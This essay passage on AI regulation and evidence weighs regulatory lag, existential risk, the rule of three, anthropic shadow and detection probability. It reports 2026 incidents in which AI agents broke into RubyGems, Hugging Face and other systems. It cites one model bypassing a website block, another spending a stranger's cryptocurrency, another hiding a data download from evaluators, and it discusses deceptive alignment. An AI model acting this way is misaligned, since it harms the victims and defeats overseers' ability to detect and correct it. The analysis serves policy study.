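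The defender can also test the rule without counting extinction. At a probability of 1 per cent, the light rule in the table is worth its cost if the loss would be at least $1 trillion. Preventing a single cyberattack at SB 1047's threshold of $500 million would not justify the rule, because even if the attack were certain, removing 1 per cent of the risk would save only $5 million. Someone who proposes such a rule therefore needs a credible case for a trillion-dollar loss, but does not need to convince anyone that AI could cause human extinction.

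## Harm that arrives too late or happens only once

Advocates of precaution often warn that a government that waits for serious harm from AI will act too late. The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (2026) made this point in September in support of slowing innovation. The warning can mean two things. The lag argument is that damage may grow while officials are still preparing their response. It applies to fraud, cyberattacks and unemployment as well as to catastrophe, and faster legislation would largely answer it. The single-event argument, which applies to very few harms, is that one disaster may leave nobody able to respond at all, however fast the government can legislate.

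### How far capability can grow during a delay

Before a law can curb a new harm from AI, someone has to notice the harm and trace it to an AI system, legislators have to pass the law, and regulators have to start enforcing it. Suppose noticing takes 3 months, tracing 6, legislating 12 and starting enforcement another 3, for a total of 24 months, and that some measure of capability, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete, doubles every 4 months. That measure would double six times before enforcement starts, so the best models would then be 64 times as capable, on that measure, as when the harm began.

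If the lag is *T* months and capability doubles every *d* months, capability rises by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*) during the lag. These figures are illustrative, and the factor depends heavily on both.

| Lag | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.8-fold | 1.7-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 12 months | 8-fold | 2.8-fold | 2-fold |
| 24 months | 64-fold | 8-fold | 4-fold |

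If legislators drafted and passed the law in advance, they would save 12 months, and the rise would shrink from 64-fold to 8-fold. The lag argument is therefore a good reason to adopt trigger rules.

Tracing the harm may take much longer than 6 months. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares transport with social media. When a vehicle fails, people can usually tell what went wrong, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. Researchers still disagree about what harm social media does, and regulators have been slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others social media. If a harm is as hard to trace as those of social media, a government that insists on a proven cause might wait decades.

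Rapid progress also makes rules go out of date. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the rise of foundation models has separated the companies that build models from those that adapt or use them, and that a law that doesn't distinguish between them may give duties to a company that cannot carry them out. If capability does rise 64-fold in two years, detailed technical requirements written today may soon apply to models that hardly anyone uses. The lag argument therefore supports giving regulators information and the power to act quickly more than it supports settling the details now.

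### Why harm need not grow with capability

A 64-fold rise in capability does not necessarily mean a 64-fold rise in harm. Harm would rise 8-fold if it grew with the square root of capability, and 4,096-fold if it grew with the square. The relationship probably differs between harms and may not be smooth. A forger who can already make a convincing fake gains little from a better tool, but a would-be poisoner whose chatbot can help with nine of the ten necessary steps may be harmless until a new model can help with the tenth.

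Harm also depends on how people use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the risks come mainly from deploying AI, not from developing it, and that deployment is slower than headlines suggest. They cite a study which found that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that most used it so rarely that it accounted for 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

Defenders can use the new capabilities too. Google has added language models to the tools it uses to find bugs in open-source software. If attackers and defenders improve at the same rate, damage from cyberattacks may stay the same, but it could rise sharply if attackers adopt the new models a year before hospitals do.

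Anyone making the lag argument therefore needs to show that a particular harm would grow quickly and be impossible to repair. In the Flash Crash of 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes, and automated trading probably played a part. Regulators responded with new curbs, including circuit breakers that halt trading during sudden falls. Acting only after the crash was tolerable because prices had largely recovered by the end of the day.

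### Harm that removes the power to respond

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the single-event argument its standard form in *Existential Risks* (2002). He classifies risks by how many people they threaten and whether those people could recover. A world war fought with conventional weapons would be global but "endurable", because humanity could eventually rebuild. An existential risk is one that could annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential.

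People have learned to manage epidemics, car accidents and industrial disasters by trial and error. With an existential risk, Bostrom writes, there is "no opportunity to learn from errors". He adds that people may find such risks hard to take seriously because they have never seen one come about. Applied to AI, his argument goes as follows:

1. Some possible AI disasters would kill everyone, or leave the survivors permanently unable to control AI.
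2. Nobody could pass an effective law after a disaster of that kind.
3. A government that will regulate only after it has observed such a disaster will therefore never prevent one.

The argument is valid, and it defeats the strict demand for observed harm wherever its first premise is true. But that premise covers far fewer kinds of harm than the dispute over SB 1047 did. After a cyberattack that cost $500 million, or even a pandemic that killed millions, governments would still exist and could still legislate. The single-event argument therefore gives no reason to prevent such events, though there are other excellent reasons to do so, mainly the suffering they would cause.

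The argument also doesn't imply a ban on everything that might be terminal. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Nobody could have learned from that mistake, so they calculated whether it could happen, and then went ahead. Bostrom counts the test as an existential risk given what people knew at the time, although physicists now know that the disaster was impossible. Like Sunstein, he favours a weak reading of the precautionary principle and warns that stronger ones can easily become "unreasonably simplistic".

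### What a clean record proves

Opponents of SB 1047 relied on the fact that no AI model had caused mass casualties. How much such a record proves depends on its length, and statisticians have a simple way of working this out, called the rule of three. Suppose that a system fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it, and that each use is independent of the others. The chance of *n* uses without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean record, one sets this chance at 5 per cent:

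(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

After a large number *n* of safe trials, one can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Casper and colleagues say its nine earlier successful launches helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. NASA's shuttles had made 24 successful flights in all. By the rule of three, that record was consistent with a failure rate of up to 12.5 per cent. The exact calculation gives 11.7 per cent, or roughly one flight in nine.

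The actual loss rate was probably much lower. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1.5 per cent. At that rate, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is about 70 per cent, so a clean record was likely even though the shuttle was much too dangerous for routine travel. NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss to bring the upper limit down to 1 in 100,000.

The record for AI catastrophes is shorter still. If each of the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 counts as one trial, four years without a catastrophe cannot rule out a yearly risk of 50 per cent at the usual level of confidence. This is no reason to believe that the risk is near 50 per cent, but it does mean that the record is nearly useless for choosing between the estimates people hold. The probability of four years without a catastrophe would be 96 per cent if the yearly risk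 were 1 per cent, and 100 per cent if there were no risk.

The rule of three applies only if every trial tests for the same failure under the same conditions, so a sceptic cannot count billions of chatbot conversations as billions of trials. A request for a recipe does not test whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, and a new model may fail where the old one did not.

### The anthropic shadow

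Extinction risk is also hard to judge from the historical record, because anyone who consults it will find that humanity has survived, whether the risk was high or low. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that historical records therefore make deadly events seem rarer than they are, and they call the missing part of the record the anthropic shadow. They focus mainly on natural hazards such as asteroids and supernovae, though they list AI among the man-made ones.

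Ćirković and colleagues use the example of a volcanic eruption on the scale of Toba, a prehistoric supervolcano. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance of such an eruption in any million years, and humans have a 10 per cent chance of surviving it. Out of 100 possible histories, each a million years long, 50 have no eruption, 5 have an eruption that humans survive, and 45 have an eruption that kills everyone. People are alive at the end of 55 of these histories, and only 5 of the 55, or one in eleven, include an eruption. The true probability, one in two, is 5.5 times as high. This ratio grows without limit as the chance of survival approaches zero, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history gives no reliable estimate of the probability of events that would certainly extinguish humanity.

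Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that humanity's survival so far is evidence about how dangerous the world is, even though no one could have observed humanity's extinction. In his view, what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, not on whether they could have had different evidence. A very dangerous world is unlikely to have survivors, so long survival is evidence that the danger is low. If he is right, an advocate of precaution can't dismiss that survival as worthless evidence on the grounds that only survivors can observe it.

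The volcano figures provide a check on this. Suppose life on a planet has survived eleven million-year periods with exactly one eruption. If the chance of an eruption is one in two per period, life lasts that long only 0.14 per cent of the time. If the chance is one in eleven, it lasts that long 39 per cent of the time. Survival thus favours the lower rate by about 280 to 1. Among planets where life has survived, a record of exactly one eruption is about four times as likely at the higher rate, which is the effect that worries Ćirković and colleagues. Together, the two pieces of evidence favour the lower rate by about 72 to 1, so the observed frequency of one in eleven is still a good guide.

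Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth from a safe distance. Unlike anyone on Earth, she could have discovered that an eruption had wiped out life there. But if she and an Earthling have the same geological evidence, they should reach the same conclusion about volcanoes. An earlier forum post, *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022), made a similar point about a planet where the colour of the sky depends on past catastrophes. Observers who already know the planet's history learn nothing more about the risk from the sky's colour.

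Thomas acknowledges that philosophers disagree about one of his steps, which concerns how to reason about chance events that affect how many observers exist. His main point still seems right, so advocates of precaution should not claim that survival is no evidence about risk. They lose little by giving up that claim. Life's survival on Earth for nearly four billion years is good evidence about asteroids and volcanoes, but frontier models have existed for only a few years. Thomas himself says that there is little evidence to go on when a catastrophe would be of a new kind.

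### Smaller failures as warnings

Large failures usually follow smaller ones, and sceptics can use this against the single-event argument. Bostrom grants that some existential risks have milder versions. Small meteorites, for example, help scientists estimate the chance of a large one. But he says most of the serious existential risks have no precedent.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect plenty of warnings from AI because they think organisations won't let a system make important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones. In their example, a robot told to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible might take the instruction literally and ignore traffic laws or try to steal the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how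 quickly companies could expand their trials.

If small and catastrophic AI failures both happen at random, and small ones are much more common, a small one will probably come first. For example, if small failures are 99 times as common, the chance that a catastrophe comes first is 1 in 100, and on average 99 small failures will precede the first catastrophe. People can learn from these small failures if they have the same causes as the catastrophe and there is enough time to act on them.

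The Challenger disaster fits this pattern. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights, and the failure of a seal destroyed the shuttle. The sceptics are right that a warning came first, but NASA kept flying, partly because every earlier flight with damaged seals had landed safely. A record of safe outcomes can thus lead people to discount smaller failures that should have alarmed them.

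Sceptics who rely on warnings have also given up the strict demand for observed harm, because a government that regulates after a small failure, such as one of the agent break-ins of 2026, acts before the catastrophe the rule is meant to prevent. A small failure would not have been enough to answer NetChoice's objection to SB 1047.

### How slowly harm spreads

Even without an early warning, people may have time to correct a mistake while its effects are spreading. Narayanan and Kapoor note that electricity did little for productivity until nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central generating station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. They expect AI to spread over decades too. They reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most relied on decades-old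 statistical techniques.

They also describe a sepsis detection tool made by the health software company Epic. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. This was a serious failure, but a hospital can stop using a bad tool. In an essay for the IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, the sociologist Steve Fuller argues more generally for optimism, on the grounds that humans lack the power to build a weapon that could annihilate everyone and can recover from the errors of normal scientific progress.

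If Fuller is right, the first premise of the single-event argument is false. But his confidence must come from experience with existing technologies, and the premise is about systems that could do things no earlier technology could. Narayanan and Kapoor have more evidence, but they describe what they regard as the median outcome without trying to assign probabilities. Someone can accept their forecast as the most likely future and still worry about a 1 per cent chance of much faster change.

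Their evidence of slow adoption also comes partly from regulated industries. They acknowledge that regulation often enforces the safety limits on important uses of AI, citing the US Food and Drug Administration's supervision of medical devices. Slow adoption caused by such rules is not proof that a government needs no rules.

Criminals can also adopt AI without the reorganisation that a hospital or factory needs. Narayanan and Kapoor propose strengthening defences that work against attackers with or without AI, such as email filters and restrictions on the materials for biological weapons. But governments have to put these defences in place before a devastating attack, so these measures too are precautions against a harm nobody has yet observed.

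### Ruling out imagined disasters

The single-event argument seems too broad. Nobody could learn from an extinction caused by any technology, real or imaginary, so the argument might justify rules against every imaginable disaster. Bostrom's own list of ways humanity might end includes the possibility that people live in a computer simulation that someone will shut down. He tentatively ranked this as more probable than extinction by a badly programmed superintelligence. Nobody would survive to learn from a shutdown either, but it is hard to see what a legislature should do about it.

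This objection is correct about the argument on its own, because whether a disaster is irreversible has no bearing on how likely it is. Druzin and colleagues, whose legal case for regulating AI relies on the irreversibility of extinction, concede that scientists have no consensus on how likely extinction is. An advocate of precaution therefore also needs a way to filter threats, and Gardiner's requirement of a realistic threat, backed by evidence for a plausible mechanism, can serve as one.

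Fears about particle accelerators show how such a filter works. Some people have speculated that collisions in an accelerator might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, or make empty space collapse into a lower-energy state. Bostrom reports that both outcomes seem impossible under the best current theories. He finds it more reassuring that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, already collide in nature with far higher energy densities than accelerators reached when he was writing. These natural collisions have happened an enormous number of times without causing such a disaster, so the rule of three implies a very low upper limit on the risk.

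Ćirković and colleagues consider the well-known argument that particle accelerators are safe because Earth has survived similar natural collisions partly misleading, since nobody would be alive to report a collision that had destroyed the Earth. If Thomas is right, Earth's survival still counts as evidence of safety. Even then, Bostrom worries that an accelerator might create conditions that do not occur in natural collisions.

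AI has no equivalent of the cosmic rays, since nothing in nature has tested what advanced models will do. But researchers have observed parts of the feared mechanisms. While trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice, Australian scientists accidentally created a form of mousepox that killed all the unvaccinated mice and half of the vaccinated ones. This made it more credible that someone could engineer a deadlier human virus, although no person had been harmed. It did not show that an AI model could help a novice engineer one, which would need a separate test.

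Narayanan and Kapoor classify catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI system causes a disaster by acting against its developers' or users' intentions, as a "speculative" risk. They call a risk speculative when it may turn out to be zero and further research could settle whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. More observations resolved the question. Calling a risk speculative in this sense is a reason to investigate it before any harm occurs.

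People will disagree about which mechanisms are plausible, and the filter will exclude real dangers that nobody yet understands. But without it, governments would have to regulate against every story about extinction, which none could do.

### Why small failures might stay hidden

Small failures give warning only if people can see them, and a sufficiently capable AI system might conceal them. Researchers use the term deceptive alignment for a system that appears to share its developers' aims during testing but behaves harmfully once it has enough power. If such a system could tell that a misstep would get it shut down or retrained, it would have a reason to behave well in every test it recognised. Narayanan and Kapoor's paperclip robot, by contrast, fails early because it is not capable enough to foresee what its owners will do.

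Concealing small failures would make a catastrophe without visible warning much more likely than in the earlier calculation. With 99 small failures for every catastrophe, the catastrophe comes first 1 per cent of the time. If 90 per cent of the small failures stay hidden, the chance of a catastrophe before any visible warning rises to about 9 per cent, and if 99 per cent stay hidden, it rises to about 50 per cent.

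Small failures can also disappear without any deception. Developers fix the faults they can see, and may leave related ones in place. Casper and colleagues give the example of social bias. Developers can fairly easily train a language model not to make openly harmful statements about a group, but researchers still find subtler bias in the ideas and words that such models associate with different groups. Someone who tested only for open hostility would conclude that the problem had gone. Some other failures cannot occur on a small scale at all. For example, a system cannot misuse a power grid until it has access to one.

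Narayanan and Kapoor accept that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, but regard it as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internal workings, use other AI systems to look for deception, and rely on safeguards outside the model if they miss it. Each gives the defender an advantage that a human fraud investigator lacks, but none is certain to keep up as models improve.

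This reasoning can become circular. If visible failures count as evidence of danger, and their absence counts as evidence that the system is hiding them, no result could be reassuring. Advocates of precaution have to say what would count against their suspicion. Researchers could, for example, build models with hidden flaws and measure how often independent auditors find them. If the auditors found nearly all of the flaws, a clean audit of a new model would be evidence of safety, though weaker evidence if the new model were better at concealment than the test models.

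## Absence of evidence when nobody is looking

An audit that finds nothing is reassuring only if the auditors would probably have found any flaw that existed, and the same is true of the public record on AI. NetChoice wrote in 2024 that nobody could point to mass casualties from a foundation model. How reassuring that was depended on the chance that someone would have noticed and reported such harm by then if it existed. Advocates of precaution argue that this chance is low for many AI harms. Events in 2026 support their argument for break-ins by AI agents, but it does not work for mass casualties, the harm NetChoice was writing about.

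### When silence is evidence

Let *O* be the odds that a harm has occurred, as someone judges them before considering the lack of reports, and let *d* be the detection probability. If the harm has occurred, the chance of hearing nothing about it is 1 − *d*. If it has not, and nobody raises a false alarm, silence is certain. By Bayes' rule, the odds after silence are

*O* × (1 − *d*).

Suppose someone starts by thinking a harm is 20 per cent likely, or odds of 1 to 4 (0.25). If *d* is 0.1, silence lowers the odds to 0.225 and the probability to about 18 per cent. If *d* is 0.95, the odds fall to 0.0125 and the probability to about 1 per cent. So the saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is false whenever *d* is above zero, though it is nearly true when *d* is small. Silence also never makes a harm more likely. Someone who learns that nobody has been looking should return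 to her earlier estimate, not go above it.

The formula applies to harm that has already happened. Estimating future harm also requires the rule of three, which assumes that every failure is reported. If only a share *d* of failures are reported, the chance of *n* uses without a reported failure is (1 − *pd*)ⁿ, where *p* is the failure rate, and the upper limit on *p* rises from about 3/*n* to about 3/(*nd*). A company that has run 10,000 agent sessions without a reported break-in can put the break-in rate below 0.03 per cent if it would have spotted every break-in, but only below 0.3 per cent if it would have spotted one in ten.

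For a harm to count as observed, someone has to notice the damage, trace it to an AI system and tell people who can act on it. If the chances of these steps are 90, 50 and 40 per cent, each assuming the earlier steps have happened, then the chance that the harm is observed, *d*, is only 18 per cent, even though someone would very likely notice the damage.

### How long the 2026 cases stayed hidden

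In May 2026, AI agents flooded RubyGems, a service that distributes code for the Ruby programming language, with malicious packages. TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure* dates the first uploads to 5 May and the main wave to 11 and 12 May. A member of RubyGems' security team announced a major attack on 12 May, and the service stopped accepting new accounts for four days. But nobody publicly connected the attack with OpenAI until 11 September, when outside researchers did so, according to CNA's *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say* (2026). OpenAI then confirmed the connection and said its agents had used the platform to reach the internet for "benign tasks".

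The researchers, from a non-profit called the Nightingale Collective, had some luck. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* reports that hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their name or author field. The agents had also fetched 49 of the same files as another group of agents, which had turned a little-known German wiki into a message board. OpenAI had confirmed that this other group was its own. Agents that hid their origin would have been harder to trace, and many of those that attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, did try to cover their tracks.

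The researchers understood from people at RubyGems that OpenAI had never told the service it was responsible for the attack. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, sees two possible explanations. Either OpenAI still could not find the attack in its own logs, even after the Hugging Face and wiki incidents, or it knew and chose not to tell RubyGems.

Other cases followed a similar course. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) covers the July attack on Hugging Face. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reports that the misconfigured tests behind Anthropic's breaches dated back to April. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (2026) mentions a June breach of an Australian government health portal. Forlini's *OpenAI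 discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI published four more incidents from June, two of which it rated critical. In one of them, according to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* (2026), a model found a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet and paid for something with it.

| Case | When it happened | When someone discovered it | When the developer's role became public |
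|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's test breaches | From April | By 30 July | 30 July |
| RubyGems (OpenAI) | 5–12 May | RubyGems noticed the attack by 12 May; researchers traced it by September | 11 September |
| Australian health portal (OpenAI) | June | LawAI gives no date | After the Hugging Face case |
| Cryptocurrency payment (OpenAI) | 26 June | September | Mid-October |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | Hugging Face by 16 July; OpenAI traced it on 20 July | Late July |
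| Fraudulent test reports by a grading model (OpenAI) | 6 October | By mid-October | By mid-October |

By the start of July, four of these cases had begun, but nobody had publicly linked any of them to OpenAI or Anthropic. Anyone who took this silence as evidence that AI agents were not breaking into other people's systems would have been wrong. The table probably makes detection look better than it was, because it can include only cases that someone eventually found. But detection may have improved since. OpenAI began reviewing its agents' past activity and published the October incident within about ten days.

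Outsiders published the wiki and RubyGems cases before OpenAI did, which gives a rough idea of how much was still undisclosed in early September. If OpenAI had by then disclosed 90 per cent of its agents' incidents, and outsiders came across two incidents at random, the chance that both would be new to the public is 1 per cent. If OpenAI had disclosed half, the chance is 25 per cent. Two cases are a tiny sample, and outsiders can find only incidents that leave traces on the public internet, but the cases are some evidence that more than a small share of incidents was still undisclosed.

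Later disclosures support the same point. On 17 September OpenAI published six incidents, the first under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By 26 September it had notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity" (TechSpot, 2026, *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings*). By mid-October its public list had reached 19 incidents, most from May or June. One incident can affect many organisations, so the difference between 19 and 100 does not measure how many incidents are missing from the list.

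### Who is watching

Developers are best placed to notice misconduct by their own agents because they hold the logs. But they run far more sessions than people can read, so they use other AI models to grade the work, and those models may not be checking for misconduct. In one of the critical June incidents, an internal OpenAI model was blocked on a government website, found a way round the block and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. The model that graded its answers marked some right and some wrong, but did not consistently flag the unauthorised access. In the other critical incident, a model downloaded 147,451 rows of non-public data from an organisation's internal system and did not tell its evaluators. OpenAI found three of the four June cases only in August or September.

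A scoring program that misses misconduct may also cause more of it. Financiarul quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who suggests that when the program fails to detect cheating, it rewards the cheating and makes the same method more likely next time. He offered this as a hypothesis about the Hugging Face attack. If he is right, a low chance of detection during training is a reason to expect more harm as well as fewer reports of it.

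Outsiders depend largely on what developers publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness, and the average was about 41. The companies met 43 per cent of the indicators on monitoring after release, 29 per cent of those on a model's impact and 25 per cent of those on how people use it. None gave detailed figures for how much people used its main model. Twelve of the 13 published evaluations of what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out. People who want stronger evidence before costly regulation helped to document how little of it companies provide. The index's co-authors include Rishi Bommasani, who led the 2024 appeal for a high evidentiary standard, and Sayash Kapoor, who doubts that anyone can estimate the risk of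 extinction.

The average had been 58 a year earlier, but the fall is hard to interpret because Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the indicators and made others stricter. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report did drop, from 74 per cent to 30 per cent, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

A company can score well and still miss what goes wrong. OpenAI met 71 per cent of the indicators on monitoring after release, well above the average, a few months before its agents attacked RubyGems. Those indicators include whether a company pays outsiders to report flaws and whether it publishes its procedure for reporting misuse. They do not measure how many incidents the company finds, and they concern released models, but OpenAI was still testing the agents that attacked RubyGems.

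Government institutes and hired testers are similarly limited because they examine the models a company gives them. Only five of the 13 companies named the outside parties they had hired to evaluate risks.

Journalists, independent researchers and victims fill some of the gaps. Their findings feed incident databases such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor. Both rely heavily on news coverage, so they tend to miss what reporters miss. Between May and September, someone compiling a database who read every article about RubyGems would have learned of an attack by unknown culprits, with no clear reason to file it under AI. A low count in such a database is therefore weak evidence that agent break-ins are rare. It is better evidence about harms that victims can recognise and want to publicise, such as a fraudster's use of a cloned voice.

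### What companies must report

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that, as of July 2025, only China and the European Union required companies to report incidents involving general-purpose AI. California has since added its own requirement in SB 53. The European and Californian requirements both leave out much of what happened in 2026.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report "serious incidents" to the European Commission's AI Office. Legislators wrote the definition of a serious incident for AI systems, meaning products set up for a particular use, and did not adapt it when they later added rules for the models inside those products. It covers incidents that lead to death or grave harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights,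 or serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI checked the Hugging Face attack against this list and found that only harm to property could plausibly apply. Even that is doubtful, because "property" seems to mean physical objects and the agents damaged none.

The Commission has tried to close this gap with guidelines under which serious cybersecurity breaches also count. LawAI finds this reading persuasive because the duty is meant to keep regulators informed, but the guidelines bind neither companies nor courts. It is also unclear whether a company must report near misses, or incidents involving only models it has never put on the EU market. An internal model did most of the damage at Hugging Face, but a model that OpenAI released on 9 July was also involved, and LawAI considers its involvement the more natural reason for the duty to apply.

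Under the duty, OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, but that attack was already public. It did not report the RubyGems attack, whose source was still secret, and has not said whether it reported the Australian breach. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may partly explain this uneven reporting.

A separate EU duty will cover incidents involving AI systems in high-risk uses. The European Commission had said the duty would apply from August 2026, but the EU has since postponed its high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

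California's SB 53 sets a higher bar, in effect requiring observed harm before a company must provide evidence. According to LawAI, three of its four categories of "critical safety incident" require physical harm to have already occurred. If a foreign state stole an unreleased model, or a developer lost control of one, the developer would have to report it under those categories only if someone died or was injured. The third category, for catastrophic risks, starts at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers models that deceive their developers, but only where the deception shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe, which a developer can rarely judge with confidence.

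When SB 53 requires a developer to report an incident, the report can be short. It must give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a plain description. The law doesn't give the state's emergency office power to order a technical investigation. Large developers must also send the office summaries of any assessments they make of the risks from using models internally, so a developer can report less by doing less assessment.

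### Why a company might not write dangers down

Companies also choose what to tell the public. In February 2023, users of Microsoft's Bing Chat, a chatbot for browsing the web, found that it sometimes deceived or threatened them. Casper and colleagues complain that Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. The harm was easy to detect because users saw the chatbot misbehave and posted the results. But the technical and management decisions behind it stayed hidden, and other developers would have needed to know about them to avoid the same mistake.

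The law can discourage a company from recording a danger even privately. Casper and colleagues quote guidance from the legal website FindLaw, which warns that an engineer's email to a supervisor about a possible design flaw may later implicate the company in a lawsuit. They also cite *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981), in which a California appeal court upheld punitive damages over the Ford Pinto's fuel tank after a trial where the evidence included the company's own crash tests. A cautious lawyer might conclude that it is safer not to create such records. Wan and colleagues suggest that fear of liability is one reason companies publish less about their models' risks than about their abilities.

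This argument rests on incentives, and companies also have incentives to look for flaws. A company that never looks may have more accidents, and a court can find it negligent for not looking. OpenAI's incident list also discloses more than a purely defensive lawyer would allow. It describes, for example, how the model that used the cryptocurrency wallet considered whether it had permission, then justified the payment by supposing that someone would steal the money anyway. But OpenAI began publishing under its framework after the Hugging Face attack had made its agents notorious, and it can stop at any time. Its openness is also no guide to companies that publish less. Wan and colleagues gave Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI no credit for monitoring after release, so a lack of reported incidents from those four is much weaker evidence that none occurred than it would be from a company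 that had searched its logs.

### What sceptics can reply

Sceptics can fairly say that many people are looking. Wan and colleagues cite an estimate that AI gained 1.2 billion consumer users in three years, and thousands of researchers try to make models misbehave. If a harm is common, even poor monitoring should reveal it. If each occurrence has a 10 per cent chance of being detected, the chance that 30 independent occurrences all go undetected is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent.

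The calculation works well for harms that appear in front of users, as they did with Bing Chat. It fails when every occurrence goes unseen for the same reason. People chatting with a released model cannot see the agents a company runs internally, and another billion such users would not have made anyone more likely to trace the RubyGems attack to OpenAI.

Sceptics are also right that nobody could hide mass casualties. If an attack using AI had killed thousands of people, the deaths would have been news everywhere, so *d* is close to 1 for the deaths themselves. NetChoice's observation was therefore good evidence that no such attack had happened, even if monitoring was poor. It is a weak guide to the future because the record is short.

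Even a visible disaster could be hard to trace to AI, as the cyberattack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions was. Investigators who catch a poisoner may never learn what he asked a chatbot. If a novice tries and fails to grow a pathogen with a model's help, there are no casualties to investigate, although his attempt would be valuable evidence about whether the next attempt might succeed.

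Another reply is that the 2026 cases did become public, mostly within about four months, which is a tolerable delay for many harms. If capability doubles every four months, as in the earlier example, the best models would be about twice as capable by the time the public found out. That is uncomfortable but leaves time to respond. A sceptic can add that the disclosures came without any general duty to publish.

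OpenAI started searching for earlier incidents only after an unusually conspicuous attack, the one on Hugging Face in July. It found most of the June incidents after that attack, and it described its inquiries into RubyGems as part of a "broader review" of its agents' activity. Had the Hugging Face attack failed or stayed private, the earlier cases might have remained unknown for much longer. The potentially most damaging part of the RubyGems attack is also the least settled. On 12 May the agents tried to steal users' access keys through a flaw that human researchers discovered only in July. The RubyGems team has since reviewed its records extensively and found no evidence that anyone used the flaw, but the outside researchers say they cannot entirely rule it out.

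That case also helps answer the most awkward objection, that "nobody has looked" can excuse any lack of evidence. Someone could say it of AI systems secretly plotting together, or of a chatbot that has become conscious and is hiding it. But under the formula, when *d* is zero, the lack of evidence leaves a person's estimate where it began, whether that was 20 per cent or one in a million. Poor monitoring therefore matters only for a threat that already has a plausible mechanism.

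An advocate of precaution also has to accept the result when somebody does look. The RubyGems team's review should lower her estimate of the chance that the agents stole keys, and should lower it more if a theft was likely to leave traces. If the review had a 90 per cent chance of finding a theft, and she had thought a theft 50 per cent likely, she should now put it at about 9 per cent. People who searched for agent break-ins found many, but fair tests of other suspicions may show them to be wrong.

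### Where silence counts

How reassuring a clean record should be depends on the harm. The ratings below are rough judgements, since nobody has measured these probabilities.

| Harm | Would anyone notice the damage? | Would anyone trace it to AI? | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack with mass casualties | Almost certainly | Often, though an attacker's use of AI may stay secret | High for the attack, lower for AI's part in it |
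| Large job losses | Yes, because statisticians count them | Slowly, and economists would dispute it | High for the losses, moderate for the cause |
| Chatbot that threatens its users | Yes | Yes | High |
| Break-in by an AI agent | Often, if the victim keeps good logs | It took four months at RubyGems | Low within weeks, higher within a year |
| Subtle bias in automated decisions | Rarely, because each person sees one decision | Only with data on many decisions | Low |
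| Failed attempt to make a weapon with AI's help | Rarely | Only from the developer's chat logs | Low |
| Deception or escape inside a laboratory | Only the developer, if anyone | Only the developer | Low for the public |

Basharzad's case for waiting is fairly strong on employment, because governments already count jobs. Someone who wants to wait for evidence of break-ins by AI agents or subtle bias has to explain who will collect it. A catastrophe would be easy to observe, but the failed attempts and laboratory escapes that might give warning of it are among the hardest events for the public to see.

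## Near misses and whether they meet the demand

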